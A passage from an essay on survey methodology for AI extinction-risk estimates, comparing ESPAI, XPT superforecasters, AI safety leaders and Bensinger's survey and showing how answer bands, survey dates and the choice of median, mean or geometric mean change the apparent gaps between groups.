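All five changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one. If each raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.6, together they would raise it about tenfold, but one alone could also account for the whole gap. Some could also have lowered the estimate while others raised it more than tenfold. Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of the assumption by showing it to a random half of the audience, and tested the bands the same way. But they still couldn't have separated the effects of self-selection, population and date.

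Part of the ten-fold gap comes from how Kestin and Soares convert answer bands into numbers. They represent each band by its midpoint. The lowest two bands were "under 5%" and "5–20%", so an ESPAI respondent who thought the risk was exactly 5% would have had to choose the second, which counts as 12.5%. Applying this conversion alone to ESPAI's median would shrink the gap from ten-fold to four-fold.

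The labels may also have affected people's answers. The 20–40% band was labeled "possible but unlikely", and the 40–60% band "roughly a coin flip". Someone who thought the outcome was possible but unlikely, and would have written 5%, might have chosen the 20–40% band because of its label. Others might have avoided "very likely" and picked a lower band than the number they had in mind.

### Several years between surveys

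ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds suggest that estimates of extinction risk don't change quickly in response to news. In the fourteen months between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. ESPAI's forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% on the general question and at 10% on the version about loss of control.

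This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The mean answer to the general question rose by 0.5 percentage points, but the 2022 sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. Grace and colleagues also expanded the survey from two venues to six, although respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

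The general question also has no deadline, so answers to it can't show a change in expected timing. Suppose someone has always given AI a 5% chance of eventually causing extinction. In 2022 they expect 40% of that risk to fall before 2100, and a year later they expect 80%. Their answer to ESPAI stays at 5%, but their answer to the XPT's question about extinction by 2100 doubles from 2% to 4%. So ESPAI's steady medians don't show that the XPT's figures would have held steady too.

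The XPT's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the safety leaders answered more than three years later, in February 2026. If the superforecasters' 0.38% had doubled by then, the range between the headline medians would have been 33-fold instead of 66-fold, and if it had risen ten-fold, the range would have been less than seven-fold. The 2023 collaboration weakly suggests that sceptical superforecasters hadn't become much more worried by that spring, but the organisers had recruited them because their estimates were low. ESPAI's 2024 round found a modest rise among machine learning researchers, but superforecasters' estimates may not have changed in the same way.

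Comparing surveys from different years can also mislead when their estimates look similar. People working on AI risk gave Bensinger a median of 30% for misalignment in 2021, and the safety leaders gave 25% in 2026. The two surveys named different outcomes and drew on different lists of people, so we can't tell from these figures whether the field became slightly less worried or much more worried over those five years.

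### Median, mean or geometric mean?

The choice of average has a large effect on the gaps between groups. Unlike the other problems, this one is easy to fix if surveyors publish the individual answers. These are three of the comparisons for which both averages exist. The 2020 survey is the one that used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe.

| Comparison | Medians | Fold difference | Means | Fold difference |
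|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 and AI safety leaders 2026 | 5% and 25% | 5 | 16.2% and 34.1% | 2.1 |
| ESPAI 2023 and Harvard audience before the event | 5% and 50% | 10 | 16.2% and 50.5% | 3.1 |
| 2020 survey and Bensinger 2021 | 10% and 30% | 3 | 23% and 40% | 1.7 |

In every row, the gap is much smaller when we use means, because very high answers raise the less worried group's mean more. The safety leaders' mean is 1.4 times their median, while the ESPAI mean is more than three times its median. The leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Many were already high, so a few extreme answers could not raise the mean as much.

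A writer can therefore correctly say that safety leaders are twice as worried as machine learning researchers, or five times as worried, depending on which average they choose. The median describes a typical member of the group. The mean is the probability you would expect to get by picking a member at random and adopting their view, so a minority who expect disaster influence it more than they influence the median.

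A third option is the geometric mean, which people find by multiplying n answers together and taking the nth root. It treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as being as large as a move from 1% to 10%, so it suits comparisons that use fold differences. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 13.2%, and their geometric mean, in per cent, is:

- (0.1 × 1 × 5 × 10 × 50)^(1/5) = 250^(1/5) ≈ 3.0

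The next table shows what happens if the least worried person gives a lower answer and the other four stay the same.

| Lowest answer | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.76% |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 5% | 13.2% | 0.012% |
| 0% | 5% | 13.2% | 0% |

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four people think. An analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number they pick, and 0.01% is no more correct than 1 in a quadrillion. Leaving the zero out is no better, because it excludes the person who saw no risk and gives a geometric mean of 7.1%, which is higher than the median of all five answers.

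Zeros matter in practice because some of the XPT's superforecasters gave them. Very small answers could also be a problem in ESPAI. AI Impacts suspects that many respondents who answered 0% or 1% really meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Correcting those answers would hardly change the mean, but if a tenth of respondents changed their answers from 1% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean of the whole group would fall to 40% of its former value.

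Questions that have already resolved provide some evidence in favour of medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the XPT participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The median may also have slightly outperformed a forecast of no change, though it didn't beat extending existing trends. This is a reason to prefer a group's median to one member's opinion, but not necessarily to the group's mean.
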